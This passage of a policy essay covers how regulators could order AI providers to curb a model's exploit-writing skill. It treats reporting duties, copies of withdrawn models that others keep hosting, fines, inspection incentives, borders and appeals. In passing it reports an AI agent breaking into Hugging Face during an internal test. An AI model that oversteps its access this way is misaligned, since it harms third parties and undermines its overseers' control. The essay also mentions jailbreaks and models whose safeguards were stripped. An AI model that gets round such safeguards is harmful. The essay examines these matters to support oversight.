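A new tool can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. For example, a model could use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs, to diagnose and fix a failed exploit.

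A successor model can also bring the skill back. The provider may still run the original model for approved customers, and a new model trained on the original's outputs could learn to write exploits. An order that names only one model would not cover the new one.

The deadlines below are illustrations, like the other numbers in the exploit order.

| Change | Who reports it, and when | New test |
|---|---|---|
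| New weights, including a successor or distilled model | The provider, 14 days before release | Every check in the protocol |
| A training service for customers | The provider, 14 days before opening it | Public use, after training the model through the service |
| A new tool, or much more computing per request | The provider, 14 days before release | Public use |
| A weaker or rewritten classifier | The provider or cloud partner that runs it, before the switch | Public use and code repair |
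| A jailbreak that produces working exploits | Whoever learns of it first, within three days | Public use, with that jailbreak |
| None | Nobody | Public use, twice a year without warning |

The last row is necessary because attackers improve even when the model doesn't change.

Fully testing every small update would be slow and expensive. Testers could first test the model on 20 vulnerabilities, for at most $40,000 in computing, and run the full test only if it exploits more than three. A model that can exploit 30 percent of such vulnerabilities would have about a one-in-nine chance of avoiding the full test, while one that can exploit 2 percent would almost never trigger it.

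Reporting duties need fixed deadlines. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership knew about its agents' use of the Austrian wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The European Commission later said it had received an incident report, but did not say when. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the AI Office has also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents during cybersecurity tests.

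### Copies the provider can still reach

A provider that replaces the model on its main servers may leave the old version running elsewhere. Cloud companies often sell access to the same model through their own services, with their own account checks. An order addressed only to the provider doesn't bind these companies, just as the FTC's order against Rite Aid did not bind the companies that had received Rite Aid's images. The regulator could name the cloud companies in the order, or require the provider to cut off any that keep offering the old version.

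The provider's employees may also keep using the old version. The exploit clause covers only what the public can get, but internal use can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An order could restrict internal use of the old version to machines without an internet connection.

Customers' fine-tuned models are easy to overlook. Many consist of the original weights plus a small file of adjustments. If the provider replaces those weights, the adjustments may stop working properly, so customers need time to retrain them. Until then, the provider could limit these models to customers whose identity it has checked.

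Backups and versions saved during training should go on the same list, with a named person responsible for each copy. If an order restricts a model, the provider can lock these copies away. It needs to delete them only if the order requires the model to be destroyed.

### Copies nobody can recall

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a family of open-weight language models, in April 2024 and took it down within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models.

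Copies were still available more than two years later. A July 2026 archive of the page for one re-uploaded copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though some were probably automated. The commercial service Featherless has also listed the model for its customers (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024).

The case shows that a developer achieves little by deleting only its own copy. It isn't evidence of what a regulator could achieve, because no authority appears to have told the hosting sites to remove the other copies. The license allowed people to share the model, and nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

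In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users organized to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the copies names like "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look them up.

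That website let people search by a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to block identical uploads. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the block would miss the compressed copies people often make to run models on a home computer.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had removed, and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 for each model. One account, Triangle104, had published 936 of the compressed versions. Its profile and models later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the files and nobody checked a sample by hand.

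### What an order can still do about released weights

An order could still make a released model harder to find and less profitable to offer. Hosting sites are the obvious place to start. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed versions that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few accounts would affect a large share of the supply, at least until others replaced them.

Removing a model from Ollama, which lets people install models with one command, might affect more applications than removing the original files. Of 1,643 applications that used models without safeguards, 43 percent mentioned Ollama and 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a model from Ollama wouldn't stop a skilled group that keeps its own copy, however.

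Hosting sites are unlikely to do much about copies unprompted. A European watchdog found that only 3 percent of the image tools it checked on Hugging Face had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). An order should require a site to remove the listed files, look for altered copies and respond to new reports within a few days.

Commercial users are easier to regulate than anonymous ones because they have customers and bank accounts. A regulator could ban companies from selling access to the model without a classifier that passes the public-use test. If a company operates through an anonymous website, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets product-safety authorities demand to know who owns the site and inspect business premises unannounced. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, such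 as a chatbot built on downloaded weights.

The regulator has the most control over releases that haven't happened yet. It could let the developer offer its next model as a hosted service but forbid publishing the weights until the model passes the further-training check.

### What disobedience costs

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to supply correct information, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million and could ruin a small one.

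The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider could dispute this if it had tried every known method and still couldn't remove the exploit skill, but not if it had ignored an order to withdraw its model.

The European Commission's procedural rules give the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing violation, that period starts when the violation ends, so a provider can't avoid a fine by prolonging the violation.

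Article 101 gives the Commission only the power to fine, although its rules for setting the amount mention a "periodic penalty payment". The omission is odd, since the Digital Services Act also lets the Commission charge a company for each day it fails to comply.

A daily penalty gives a company a reason to comply sooner only if it is large enough. The Dutch court's penalty of €100,000 a day over Grok's sexualized images adds up to €36.5 million a year. At that rate, it would take more than 16 years to reach €600 million, the largest fine possible under Article 101 for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. If a model brought in a tenth of that provider's revenue, taking it off sale would cost about €5.5 million a day. For a large company, the threat of withdrawal is therefore probably stronger than that of a fine or a daily penalty.

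American judges can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys a court order. They can fine it a growing amount each day until it complies, and jail executives who deliberately refuse. These powers are a strong threat only if the order is precise, as *LabMD* showed. For an FTC order, each day of continued disobedience can also count as a separate violation with its own civil penalty.

### How inspections change the incentive

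A large fine does little to deter a company that expects nobody to check. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as a game between an inspector and a company that must delete people's data from a model. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete by setting the ε from the formal definition of unlearning. A lower ε means more thorough deletion but a worse model.

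The inspector runs m tests, and failing one is enough for a penalty. A company that fails must pay a fine and then delete the data to the required level, ε₀. With one parameter set to 1, as in the main analysis, the company faces these numbers:

> chance of failing = 1 − e^(−m × ε)
>
> expected cost = K/ε + chance of failing × (fine + K/ε₀ − K/ε)

K/ε is what the company loses because deletion makes its model worse. The last part of the second line is the fine plus the money it had saved by deleting too little.

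Suppose K is €1 million, the required level is 0.1 and the fine is €10 million. Deleting to the required level costs the company €10 million in lost performance, while stopping at 0.25 costs €4 million. With one test, a company at 0.25 has a 22 percent chance of failing, so its expected cost is 4 + 0.22 × 16, or about €7.5 million. The expected cost at the required level is about €11 million, because even a compliant company has a 10 percent chance of failing. Stopping at 0.25 is the company's cheapest choice.

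| Tests | Fine | ε the company chooses (0.1 required) | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 5 | €10 million | 0.13 | 47% |
| 10 | €10 million | 0.10 | 63% |
| 1 | €20 million | 0.20 | 18% |
| 1 | €100 million | 0.10 | 10% |

In this example, the inspector can make the company comply by running ten times as many tests or by charging ten times the fine. Both have diminishing returns. The first four extra tests bring the company most of the way to the required level, and the next five bring it the rest of the way.

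The 63 percent in the third row shows a weakness in the model, because that company has complied with the law but will probably still fail one of the ten tests. A real inspector would have to allow a margin of error, as the exploit protocol does.

The model also assumes that the company cares only about money, that the inspector knows how much deletion harms the AI model, and that each test is as good as theory allows and independent of the others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of the same AI model may share errors. They studied data deletion, not capability removal, and their experiments used a handwritten-digit recognition program with 7,850 weights.

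They also find that an inspector does better by announcing the number of tests in advance. But they count fines as income for the inspector, and if the inspector cares enough about that income, announcing leads to fewer tests and less thorough deletion. A regulator worried about exploits shouldn't value fines for the revenue. It could announce a minimum number of tests each year, so that companies take the threat seriously, and keep the dates and test items secret.

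The same trade-off applies to the exploit order. Suppose removing the skill would make the model worse at coding, and the provider with €20 billion in turnover expects to lose €300 million in sales as a result. The largest possible fine is €600 million. Considering the fine alone, the provider has a financial reason to obey only if the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent. To get a rich provider to comply, the regulator would need frequent tests and a credible threat of withdrawal.

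### Orders that stop at a border

According to the European Commission's guidance, the AI Act's rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. This gives the Commission a contact, but it can't easily collect a fine from a company with no money or customers in Europe, as the Clearview AI case suggests. If such a company publishes open weights, the Commission can act only against the sites and businesses in Europe that offer them.

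A provider with European customers has more to lose, but it might leave the EU market. It can block users there by their internet address, but people can get around this with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Checking payment details and business registrations would stop more of them.

Withdrawing a model from one market works best when the people at risk are its own users, but the victims of exploits are usually other people. If a model is withdrawn from France, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff would lose a tool for finding the flaw first. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Cornelißen. An order that restricts a model in Europe should therefore exempt defenders such as ENISA and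 hospital security staff.

Regulators could do more by acting together. Christoph describes an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. If they accepted the same exploit test, each could act on a single result under its own law, and a provider would have fewer large markets in which to avoid an order. But governments that want the strongest model for their own security agencies may not agree to weaken it.

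### Lifting an order, and appealing against it

The European Commission's text of Article 93 doesn't specify when a restriction ends. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen a closed case if its measures don't work, the provider breaks its commitments, or the risk changes significantly. They don't give the provider a matching right to have a measure lifted, though it could argue that the measure is no longer "necessary and appropriate". The Commerce Department also didn't publish a standard for lifting controls when it lifted those on Fable 5.

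An order against a capability should expire after a year unless the regulator renews it on the basis of a new test. Models change too quickly for the 20-year terms the FTC uses. The provider should also be able to ask for an earlier end on any of these grounds:

- The model has passed every check in the protocol twice, six months apart.
- The evidence was wrong, for instance because the model had copied its exploits from a published solution.
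- The provider has retired the model and secured or deleted every copy.
- The skill has become so common that the order no longer protects anyone.

The last ground for lifting an order, that other models have the same skill, will cause the most argument. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so by the time an order is a year old, anyone may be able to download a model that writes exploits equally well. Keeping the order would then mostly hurt one provider and its customers. But if regulators lift orders whenever competitors catch up, every provider has a reason to wait for that to happen. A fair rule would lift the order only if the skill is available from models that the regulator has no practical way to restrict.

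The EU already has a reasonable procedure for appeals. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the clause that gives AI providers the same rights as other companies under the EU's product-safety regulation. The authority must give its reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. After an urgent measure, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

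The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

A court case may take years, by which time the model will be obsolete. The order normally stays in force during the case unless the judges grant a separate request to suspend it. Many disputes about an exploit order would be about the test itself, and a second team could settle these much faster by repeating the test on new vulnerabilities within a month. The provider should keep the original weights in secure storage until the time for appeals has passed, so that it can restore the model if it wins.
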